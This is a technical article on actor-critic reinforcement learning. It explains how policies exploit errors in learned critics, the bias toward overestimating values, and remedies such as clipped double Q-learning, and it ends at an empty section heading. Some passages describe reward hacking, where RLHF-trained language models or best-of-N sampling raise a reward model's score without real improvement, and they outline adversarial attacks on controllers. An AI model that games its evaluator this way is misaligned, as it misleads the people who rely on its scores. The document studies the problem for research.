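# Policies that exploit their own critics, and what robust value estimation requires

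## Actors, critics and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Actor-critic methods, a large family of reinforcement learning methods, train an actor and a critic together. The actor, also called the policy, chooses the actions. The critic is a learned function that estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run, and training changes the actor to raise that estimate. This works well when the estimate is good, but if the critic rates a poor action too highly, training makes the actor favour that action. Companies that build language models use a similar arrangement, in which a network trained on human preferences scores the model's answers, and they have the same problem.

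### Values and Bellman targets

Take a robot arm with a single motor. Many times a second a controller reads the arm's angle and speed, which together make up the state s, and picks a torque for the motor, which is the action a. A reward r follows, larger the closer the hand is to some target, and the arm arrives in a new state s′. The policy is the rule that turns states into torques. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time and not only at the next step, so the usual measure of success is the discounted return:

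r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the arm applies torque a in state s and follows its policy from then on. One could measure it by running the arm from the same state many times and averaging the results, but this is slow. A faster method uses the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the torque the policy picks in the next state s′. The quantity r + γQ(s′, a′) can therefore serve as a training target for the critic.

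Suppose a torque of +1 newton-metre earned a reward of 0.5, and the critic's estimate for the next state and torque is 8.0. The target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.7. If the critic currently outputs 7.0 for the first torque, a training step raises that output slightly. Only the 0.5 came from the arm. The 8.0 is the critic's own output at a torque the actor picked, so any error in it goes into the target.

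### The actor-critic loop

With a handful of possible actions, a program can compute Q for each and take the highest, and no separate actor is necessary. Motors make this hard. An arm with seven joints and only three torque settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 combined actions, as Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out, and fine control needs far more settings than three. Their algorithm, DDPG, trains a second network μ(s) that outputs the torque directly. It runs as follows:

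1. The arm applies the actor's torque plus some random noise, so that it tries a variety of actions. The program stores what happened, as a record (s, a, r, s′), in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch of records, computes the Bellman target for each, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.
3. For the states in that batch, the program computes the slope of the critic's output with respect to the torque, at the torque the actor currently gives. It then changes the actor's parameters so that the torque shifts uphill.
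4. The loop starts again with the changed actor.

In practice, the targets in step 2 come from slowly updated copies of the two networks, because targets that change abruptly make training unstable. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) give an example of the scale of training in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, where they train a simulated two-legged runner with soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm of this family. The runner takes 100 random steps to start the buffer, which holds up to 100,000 records. Training then updates both networks at every step, using batches of 256 records. The runner can run after about 200,000 steps.

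Step 3 updates the actor using only the critic, without trying the new action on the arm. If the actor outputs +1.00 in some state and the critic's estimate rises with torque there, the next version might output +1.02, whether or not that is a better torque. An earlier theorem, on which Lillicrap and colleagues build, shows that the slope of the *true* Q gives the direction in which the policy's real performance improves. The theorem does not cover the loop's use of a learned critic in place of the true Q. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent, which is a useful description because the actor has no other measurement to go by. Vernade and colleagues state that the usual update for the critic can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that the popular algorithms have no guarantee against this.

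Some actors output a probability distribution over torques instead of a single torque. Training can then sample torques and raise the probability of those the critic rates above average. It can also differentiate through the critic, as DDPG does. Vernade and colleagues describe this second method as typically more effective.

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learning in a task with only one decision, based on a pump in a water treatment plant. The policy sets three controller parameters, the pump runs for 55 seconds, and the reward reflects how well the flow kept to its set level. There is no next state, so fitting the critic is ordinary regression on stored pairs of settings and rewards, which makes it easy to see what a critic adds. The policy update can use a blend, λ times the measured reward plus (1 − λ) times the critic's estimate.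 At λ = 1 it uses only measured rewards, which are noisy but right on average. At λ = 0 it uses only the critic, which can rate settings that weren't just tried and so gets more out of old data, but also passes its errors on to the policy.

Over more than 33,000 runs, Shah and colleagues found that a common default, a Gaussian policy trained through the critic's gradient, was among the least reliable choices. They measured variation between runs and sensitivity to tuning, so their results show that a standard design can be fragile even on a one-step problem, but don't prove that the policies were exploiting critic errors.

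An arm that keeps running can correct its critic's errors. It tries the overrated torque and receives a low reward, and training on that record lowers the critic's estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction. It drops step 1 and repeats steps 2 and 3 on a fixed set of records, perhaps logs from human operators, because new trials would be expensive or dangerous. Torques unlike anything in the logs are out-of-distribution for the critic, so its estimates for them are extrapolations that no trial ever tests.

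### Reward models and language models

Nobody has a formula for the helpfulness of an answer, as engineers do for the distance between a hand and a target, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF treats the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose methods OpenAI carried over to ChatGPT, the reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts and the final stage used 31,000.

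The preferences usually come as comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

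The final stage rarely maximizes the score alone. It maximizes

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37; if nothing has changed it is zero.

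The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. One extra point of reward therefore raises a response's odds against another by a factor of about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so a penalty with a small β only weakly constrains the policy.

This is a simple problem compared with the arm. Each prompt comes from a dataset and the response ends the episode, so the standard setup has no next state and no Bellman target. The reward model replaces the critic as the source of the learned score that training pushes up. PPO, the usual training algorithm, also fits a value network, but mainly to reduce noise in the updates. We use "evaluator" for any learned scorer that something is optimized against, including critics and reward models.

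A language model's responses can be optimized without changing its weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. A larger N raises the chance of finding an excellent answer, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also raises the chance of finding one that the reward model overrates. Both training and sampling can lead to overoptimization, or reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving.

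RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes how developers combine it with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. These rewards don't require a learned estimate of preferences, but they work only for tasks that a program can check. Developers still rely on learned evaluators for tone, helpfulness and much of safety.

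### Adversarial examples

Researchers on image classifiers had met a related weakness before DDPG appeared. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one gradient step is often enough. Ordinary training computes how the error J depends on the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce it. The attack leaves the weights alone, computes how J depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

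x_new = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

OpenAI introduces adversarial examples with an image of a panda that a network labels a gibbon with high confidence after the pixels are changed. The change to each pixel, ε, was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

Such tiny changes work because there are many of them and they all push the score in the same direction. If a scorer adds up 150,000 pixel values with weights of average size 0.01, moving each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues found the effect in very simple models too. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after one such step, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

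Step 3 of the actor-critic loop also computes the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input, but the input is the torque instead of the pixels. Unlike the attacker, the basic actor update has no correct label to overturn. The attacker also stays within ε of a real image, while only the motor's range limits how far the torque can move over many steps.

### Overstatement and regret

Two numbers describe how badly an optimizer has fared against an evaluator. Write Q for the true value of an action in a given state, Q̂ for the estimate, â for the action with the highest estimate and a⋆ for the action that is truly best. Then

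overstatement = Q̂(â) − Q(â)

regret = Q(a⋆) − Q(â)

Overstatement is the error at the action the optimizer selected. Regret is the value lost by selecting that action. (Reinforcement learning theory also uses "regret" for losses summed over all of training.) The table gives invented figures for the arm in one state, with five torques and a log of 1,000 trials.

| Torque (newton-metres) | Trials in the log | True value Q | Estimate Q̂ | Error Q̂ − Q |
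|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 150 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 240 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 310 | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| +1 | 290 | 8.0 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| +2 | 10 | 6.0 | 9.2 | +3.2 |

The critic's estimate is highest for +2, but the best torque is +1. The critic overstates the value of +2 by 9.2 − 6.0 = 3.2, and choosing it gives a regret of 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0. The critic is decent by the usual standards, with a mean absolute error of about 0.22 over the log, but the optimizer chose the one row where that average is almost no guide to the error. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) explain in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that picking the maximum of noisy estimates favours those that err upward. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot establish how well the policy will do, because that depends on the gap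 in true utility at the response the optimizer picks.

Either the overstatement or the regret can be zero while the other is positive. If the critic overrated all five torques by exactly 3.2, the arm would choose +1, with an overstatement of 3.2 and no regret. If instead the critic were exact everywhere except at +1, where its estimate was 5.0, the arm would choose one of the torques worth 6.0, with no overstatement and a regret of 2.0. In general, regret equals the overstatement at the chosen action, plus the amount by which the critic underrates the best action, minus the chosen action's estimated lead over the best action. For the values in the table, this gives 3.2 + 0.2 − 1.4 = 2.0.

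Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, so the learned score and the true utility must be on the same scale before the difference between them can measure overstatement. Regret does not require this step, because both of its terms are true values.

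## How policy improvement turns critic error into overestimation

A critic can be right on average and still mislead the policy that learns from it. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why this happens in Q-learning, an older method that has no actor. Q-learning chooses from a short list of actions, and its target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′), uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it favours upward errors.

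### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose each action's estimate equals its true value plus an error that averages zero, and let a⋆ be the action that is truly best. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for a⋆, and the estimate for a⋆ averages out to Q(a⋆). Therefore

E[maxₐ Q̂(a)] ≥ maxₐ Q(a)

The two sides are equal only if a⋆ always has the top estimate.

The gap grows with the number of actions compared. If all actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.6 on average for 2 actions, 1.5 for 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports the same growth in simulation. The gap also depends on how the errors are distributed. Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between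 −ε and ε, which gives an average excess of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) for n actions. With ε = 1, the excess is 0.67 for five actions and stays below 1 for any number of actions.

These figures describe the worst case, in which all actions are equally good. When one action is better than the rest by a margin too large for the errors to reverse, the maximum always selects it and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected overestimation to cause more trouble in navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, than in games with few good moves.

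They also warned that the errors of a real function approximator are rarely independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues derived a bound that doesn't require independence. If m actions are equally good, and the errors on them sum to zero and have mean square C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For five torques and C = 1, that minimum is 0.5, and it is reached when the critic rates four torques 0.5 too high and one 2 too low.

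This excess is measured against the best action's true value, so it equals the overstatement minus the regret. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse.

### Bootstrapping

An excess of 0.1 in one target may look harmless, but the critic learns from that target and then supplies part of the next one. Suppose the estimates in the next state are already too high by e, and taking the maximum adds a further b. After discounting, the target is too high by γ(e + b). Once training settles, this must equal e itself, so

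e = γb/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.1, the excess is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, because a discount factor closer to 1 adds up the bias over more steps.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out when this should ruin a policy. In their analysis, an agent earns a reward of 1 only on reaching a goal, so the correct values rise along the path to it. The accumulated bias is largest in states many steps from the goal, which counteracts that rise. They expected learning to fail if the discount factor γ exceeded 1/(1 + b), which is about 0.91 for b = 0.1. When they trained a simulated robot with five possible movements, their best function approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest value they tried. With one of the weaker approximators, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

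Random rewards can cause the same problem even when a program stores every value exactly in a table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied Q-learning to roulette. At each turn the player picks one of 170 one-dollar bets or walks away, earning $0, and nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. Even after updating every action 100,000 times, Q-learning with γ = 0.95 valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that shrank more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60, still far too high for bets that lose money on average.

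Overestimating every action by the same amount does not harm the policy, but in practice the errors are uneven. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, on 49 Atari games and found that it overestimated its values in all of them. It still played Pong optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores dropped as the estimates rose sharply.

### The actor's gradient step

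Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under one important assumption, the same bias appears in actor-critic methods like DDPG. This isn't obvious, because these methods only move the actor's output slightly toward higher estimates rather than searching a list for the highest one.

Their proof compares two small updates of equal length to the current policy. One follows the critic's slope and produces π_approx. The other follows the slope of the true value function and produces π_true, which no real algorithm can compute because it doesn't know the true values. Write Q̂(π) for the critic's estimate of the actions that policy π picks, averaged over states, and Q(π) for the true average value of those actions, assuming that the old policy takes over afterwards. If the steps are small enough, two inequalities hold:

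1. Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q̂(π_true), because following the critic's slope is the fastest way to raise the critic's estimate.
2. Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_approx), because following the true slope is the fastest way to raise the true value.

The assumption joins them. It requires that the critic not underrate the truly improved policy on average, so that Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true). Then

Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_approx)

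and the critic's estimate for the policy that training actually produces is at least as high as its true value.

The assumption excludes critics that are too low on average at π_true. If a critic is 3 points too low everywhere, its slopes are correct, so the two updates give the same policy and the estimate stays 3 points too low. The proof also allows equality throughout, as with a perfect critic. It requires the two steps to be equally long, which ordinary training does not ensure. Without equal lengths, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stronger condition that the critic's average estimate is exactly right for policies along a stretch from the current one towards π_true.

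Overestimation can occur even when the joining assumption fails. Suppose the arm's actor outputs a torque of +1.00, where the critic's estimate and the true value are both 8.00. For each extra newton-metre, the true value falls by 1 but the critic's estimate rises by 1. A step of 0.02 up the critic's slope gives a torque of +1.02, with an estimate of 8.02 and a true value of 7.98, so the critic overrates the new torque by 0.04. The same step up the true value's slope would have given +0.98, which the critic underrates by 0.04, so the assumption fails. The overestimate comes from the error in the critic's slope, since its estimate at the starting torque was correct.

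To see whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d, which simulate a one-legged and a two-legged robot. At intervals, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the replay buffer. The critic's estimates were clearly higher on both tasks. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported that DDPG's estimates at the end of training were too high by 315 on Hopper and 391 on Walker2d.

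A single actor step adds very little to such a gap. The rest builds up through the critic's own targets, as it does in Q-learning. A network never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and the remainder is the temporal-difference error δ:

Q̂(s, a) = r + γ E[Q̂(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a)

Replacing Q̂(s′, a′) by the same expression, and repeating this for each later step, gives

Q̂(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

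The critic estimates the return minus the discounted sum of all later temporal-difference errors. If that error, δ, were −0.1 at every step, the estimate would be too high by 10 at γ = 0.99. Each training step reduces the error only on a small batch of records and doesn't guarantee that it is small elsewhere.

Fujimoto and colleagues also ran a test on Hopper that separates the critic's role from the actor's. They trained critics with target networks that copied the main networks either slowly or at once. When they held the policy fixed, the values converged at every copying speed, though less smoothly when copying was fast. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast copying made the values diverge. In this experiment, bootstrapping therefore led to divergence only when combined with an actor that followed the critic's errors and whose new actions went into the critic's next targets.

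### Two critics and their minimum

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy for overestimation in Q-learning, keeps two value estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To build a target for A, it chooses the action that A rates highest and uses B's value for that action. An overestimate in A can still affect which action is chosen, but it no longer inflates the target. If B is right on average, its value for the chosen action averages out to that action's true value, which is at most the value of the best action. In this setting, the method can therefore underestimate the best action's value but doesn't overestimate it on average. On roulette, it reached sensible values much faster than Q-learning.

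Double DQN applies the idea to deep networks without training a second network. The current network chooses the action, and the target network, a delayed copy of it, estimates that action's value. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the median score over 49 Atari games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

Double Q-learning and Double DQN both work less well with an actor. An actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its delayed copy are nearly the same function, and an action that one overrates is usually overrated by the other. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the actor-critic form of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG. They also tried the original Double Q-learning design, with two actors and two critics, where each critic's target uses the other critic's value. This reduced the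 bias but did not remove it, because the critics are trained on the same replay buffer and on each other's outputs, so their errors are not independent. In some states the second critic rates the first actor's choice even higher than the first critic does, and using the second critic's value then makes the overestimation worse.

Their solution, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of the two values:

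y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′))

In the earlier example, the torque earned a reward of 0.5, γ was 0.9, and the first critic valued the next state and torque at 8.0, giving a target of 7.7. If the second critic's value is 7.4, taking the minimum lowers the target to 7.16. If the second critic's value is 8.6, the minimum leaves the target at 7.7, while plain Double Q-learning would raise it to 8.24. With the minimum, the second critic can lower a target but never raise it. Taking the minimum also favours states where the critics' errors vary little, because the lower of two very noisy values tends to be very low.

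The full algorithm, TD3, makes two more changes to DDPG. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its error first. It also adds a little noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow peak in the critic has less influence. A single actor learns from the first critic, and both critics share a target. Soft actor-critic also uses the minimum of two critics.

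Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the minimum contributes by replacing it and keeping the rest of TD3 unchanged. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No clipped double Q-learning | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
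| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Taking the minimum helped a lot on three of the robots. On HalfCheetah it was slightly worse than no correction, and later work has found the same exception.

### Underestimation

The minimum of two estimates is biased downwards. For two independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, the lower one averages about −0.56. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this bias because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates, which brings their inflated values into the targets, and away from actions that the critic underrates, whose values mostly stay out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes underestimation as usually less dangerous, since it may slow learning but does not drive the actor towards actions that only appear valuable.

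This argument is strongest when the robot can't try anything new. An arm that keeps running soon corrects its estimate of an overrated torque, but it may go a long time without trying an underrated one, leaving that estimate uncorrected. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (Saglam, Duran and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection, that low estimates can keep an agent away from good actions for a long time.

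They also worked out when the minimum goes too far. Suppose both critics are too high by ε on average, their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. In this case their formula for the average error of the minimum becomes

ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

With ε = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a small overestimate of +0.10 remains. If σ rises to 3, the result is an underestimate of −0.70. If ρ is 1, the critics make identical errors and taking the minimum corrects nothing. The size of the correction thus depends on how noisy the critics are and how similar their errors are, neither of which has much to do with the size of the original bias.

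Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's estimates with actual returns and found that the critics overestimated early in training and underestimated later. The underestimation kept growing on Ant, a four-legged robot, but levelled off on several other tasks. Their algorithm adds a third critic and uses min(max(Q̂₁, Q̂₂), Q̂₃). For independent errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, this halves the downward bias, from 0.56 to 0.28.

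Measurements by Chen and colleagues show that the sign of the bias does not determine how good a policy is. DASC, one of their algorithms, has two actors. Its target is a weighted average of two values. The first is the minimum of two critics' estimates for one actor's action, and the second is a single critic's estimate for the other actor's action. Lowering the weight on the minimum moves the bias steadily from underestimation towards overestimation. The table gives each algorithm's average bias and, after the slash, its average return, from five runs per task.

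| Task | DDPG | TD3 | DASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 / 641 | −187 / 3,811 | −139 / 5,524 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 / 9,958 | −238 / 10,105 | −47 / 12,137 |
| Hopper | +315 / 1,712 | −23 / 3,197 | −27 / 3,665 |
| Walker2d | +391 / 2,063 | −82 / 4,360 | −73 / 5,050 |

On HalfCheetah, DDPG and TD3 had almost the same return, although their biases had opposite signs. On Hopper, TD3 had a smaller bias than DASC but a lower return. DASC's second actor also changes which actions the robot tries, so bias alone cannot explain its gains. The best weight on the minimum ranged from 0 on HalfCheetah to 0.9 on Hopper, and Chen and colleagues chose it separately for each task.

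Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, replaces the second critic with an explicit penalty. A single critic outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each action, where σ reflects how much the one-step targets vary. The target uses μ − βσ, so β sets the amount of pessimism. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 lifted the final score on Hopper from 1,132 to 3,364, but cut the score on HalfCheetah from 14,490 to 7,603. With β chosen for each task, the method beat a version using the minimum of two critics on eight of nine tasks. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the minimum has no such setting to adjust. Özalp calls the choice of β the method's main bottleneck.

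An algorithm can measure the critic's bias during training and use it to set the amount of pessimism, which then doesn't have to be chosen by hand. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) compares the critic's recent estimates with the returns that the policy actually earned. If the estimates were too high, the algorithm makes the next targets more pessimistic, and if they were too low, less so. The returns don't contain the critic's bias, but a single return is noisy, so the algorithm averages over about 5,000 recent steps before each small adjustment. When applied to a method that discards the highest predictions from an ensemble of critics, this approach matched the results of tuning the number of discarded predictions for each task. It needs fresh returns from the current policy, so it can't be used in offline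 reinforcement learning.

Researchers still disagree about whether critics should value actions more pessimistically or more greedily. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that TD3 and similar methods still overestimate, and proposes a pessimism that varies randomly and adapts during training. It also cites a rival diagnosis, that critics give the actor too weak a signal and should be greedier. The claim that TD3 overestimates is compatible with the negative biases that Chen and colleagues measured, because those biases are averages. A critic can be 82 points too low on average and still greatly overrate a particular torque in a particular state.

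## How far the policy behaves like an adversary

A critic's average bias doesn't show whether training will lead the actor to the torques that the critic overrates most. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) expect that it will, and they call the actor's training a "quasi adversarial" search for overestimated values. The mathematics partly supports the comparison to an adversary. Experiments with a fixed critic also support it, but much of the overestimation during training has another cause.

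### The same gradient

Both the attack on an image classifier and the actor's update follow a gradient with respect to a network's input. Lillicrap and colleagues use the chain rule to turn that gradient into a change in the actor's parameters θ:

change in θ ∝ average over states of ∇ₐQ̂(s, a) · ∇_θ μ(s), taken at a = μ(s)

The critic's slope, ∇ₐQ̂, is the factor that resembles the attack. The other factor converts the desired change in torque into a change in the actor's weights.

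Attacks on trained controllers use the critic's gradient directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes an attack that falsifies a policy's sensor readings to lower Q̂. It chooses the direction of the change by multiplying ∇ₐQ̂, the critic's gradient with respect to the action, by the gradient of the actor's output with respect to the state. Actor training would instead use the gradient of the actor's output with respect to its weights. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with a variant of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack and limits the size of the change.

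The attack in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) is even closer to actor training, because it alters the torque itself. It uses 30 gradient steps to search for the change δ, no larger than ε, that minimizes Q̂(s, μ(s) + δ). If it maximized Q̂ instead and had no limit on δ, it would search for the torque that the critic rates highest, as actor training does.

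### How the actor differs from an attacker

An attacker looks only for errors, while the actor climbs the critic's estimate for any reason. Write e for the critic's error, so that Q̂ = Q + e. Then

∇ₐQ̂ = ∇ₐQ + ∇ₐe

and the actor follows the sum. Suppose the true value of torque a is 8 − 2(a − 1)², which peaks at +1, and the critic's error is e = a. At a torque of 0, the true value contributes a slope of 4 and the error a slope of 1, so most of the climb is real improvement. At +1 the true slope is zero, and only the error moves the actor further. It stops at +1.25, where the estimate is 9.125 and the true value 7.875. The same update thus improves the policy early on and exploits the critic later, once few real improvements remain.

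In this example, the true value falls fast enough to stop the actor soon after the peak. Nothing else would have stopped it before the motor's limit, because the actor has no radius ε. Voelcker and colleagues add "quasi" for this reason. *The problem with DDPG* (2019) shows how far an actor can drift. In its experiment, DDPG trained in an environment that never gives a reward, so every action was worth exactly zero. In ten runs, small accidental slopes in the critic were enough to push the actor quickly to one end of its range, −0.1 or +0.1, and it then gave that action in every state. The drift was harmless in this environment, but it would be a problem wherever extreme actions do harm.

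An attacker can also compute a separate change for each image, whereas a single actor network produces the torques for all states. A weight change that exploits an error in one state may lower the estimate in others, so errors that many states share influence the actor more than isolated ones. The actor is therefore less able than an attacker to find errors in any single state, but an error it does exploit can spoil its behaviour in many states.

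Finally, the actor's choices change the critic, whereas an adversarial attack leaves the classifier unchanged. The critic's Bellman targets depend on those choices even in offline training, when no new trials can correct the result.

### Three explanations of overestimation

The overestimation bias that Thrun and Schwartz described can arise from random error alone. A stronger optimizer compares more candidates, so the bias grows, but slowly. Reducing the noise should help, as should adding a second critic with independent errors.

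A second explanation is that the critic extrapolates badly to actions outside its data and then trains on its own extrapolations. Suppose the critic is Q̂ = w × torque, no reward ever arrives, γ is 0.9, and every logged action is a torque of +1. If w starts at 1, the actor chooses the motor's maximum torque, say +2. The critic's estimate for a logged action is 1.0, but the target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training raises w to 1.8, which raises the target to 3.24. The estimates keep growing without limit, even for the logged torque, although the actor does no more searching after it first reaches +2. If the logged actions were at +2 instead, the estimate would be 2w and the target 1.8w, so w would shrink to its correct value of zero.

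According to Voelcker and colleagues, training a critic that is linear in fixed features is stable if the current policy matches the policies that collected the data, but there is no general guarantee of stability once they differ.

Under the adversarial explanation, the critic has a few very large errors that random sampling would rarely hit, and the actor reaches them by following the critic's gradient. The table shows what to expect in each case.

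| Explanation | Stronger search | Many updates on the same data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of random error | Overstatement grows slowly | No runaway growth | Helps wherever it reduces noise |
| Extrapolation and divergence | Worse if actions move away from the data | Estimates can explode, even for logged actions | Helps if it covers the actor's current actions |
| Adversarial search | Estimate rises while true value falls | The actor gets closer to the critic's false peaks | Corrects the errors found, until the search finds others |

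All three can operate in the same training run. Separating them requires an experiment that changes the search, the number of updates or the data while holding the rest fixed.

### A stronger search against a fixed critic

In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed critic for simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a reference policy to imitate the actions in a dataset, and separately trained the critic with targets that used only actions from that dataset. The critic influenced the robot's choices only after training ended, so those choices could not affect the critic's targets.

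The reference policy is a flow policy, a generative model that turns random numbers into an action over many small steps. Here an action is five commands that the robot carries out in order. At each step, guidance adds a multiple of the critic's gradient, which steers the process towards actions with higher estimates. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to compute that gradient. The simplest takes it at the unfinished action. They call this the out-of-distribution (OOD) gradient, because the critic was trained only on finished actions. Their own method, QGF, first predicts the finished action in one large step and takes the gradient there. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws several finished actions from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest critic estimate.

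Over 20 tasks, the OOD gradient produced actions with higher value estimates than best-of-N or any other gradient method, but the agent using it performed poorly, far behind QGF. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues measured how far each method's actions lay from the nearest action in the dataset, using 256 observations per task. The OOD gradient's actions were the farthest away. QGF's estimates came close to those of best-of-N, and it performed better than best-of-4 and slightly worse than best-of-16. Apart from the OOD gradient, methods with higher estimates also tended to perform better.

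The adversarial explanation predicts this pattern, in which a search reaches higher scores and worse results by leaving the data. But the OOD gradient can mislead even when the critic is perfect. In a one-dimensional example where Q was exactly the negative squared distance to the best action, the gradient still steered the policy to a worse action at every strength tested. A badly computed gradient may therefore account for part of the poor performance, though it doesn't explain why the critic rated the finished actions so highly. The result also varied between tasks, and on the easiest of five harder environments, where the robot had to reach specified goals, the agent with the OOD gradient did better than QGF.

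Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of the search while keeping QGF's better gradient. In most environments, raising the guidance weight greatly improved performance at first, but too large a weight could reduce it by pushing actions outside the range of the data. Performance also fell on some tasks when they trained the critic on half or a quarter of the dataset, but giving the reference policy less data made little difference. In these tests, the quality of the critic's gradient therefore mattered more than the quality of the policy it steered.

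### Divergence during training

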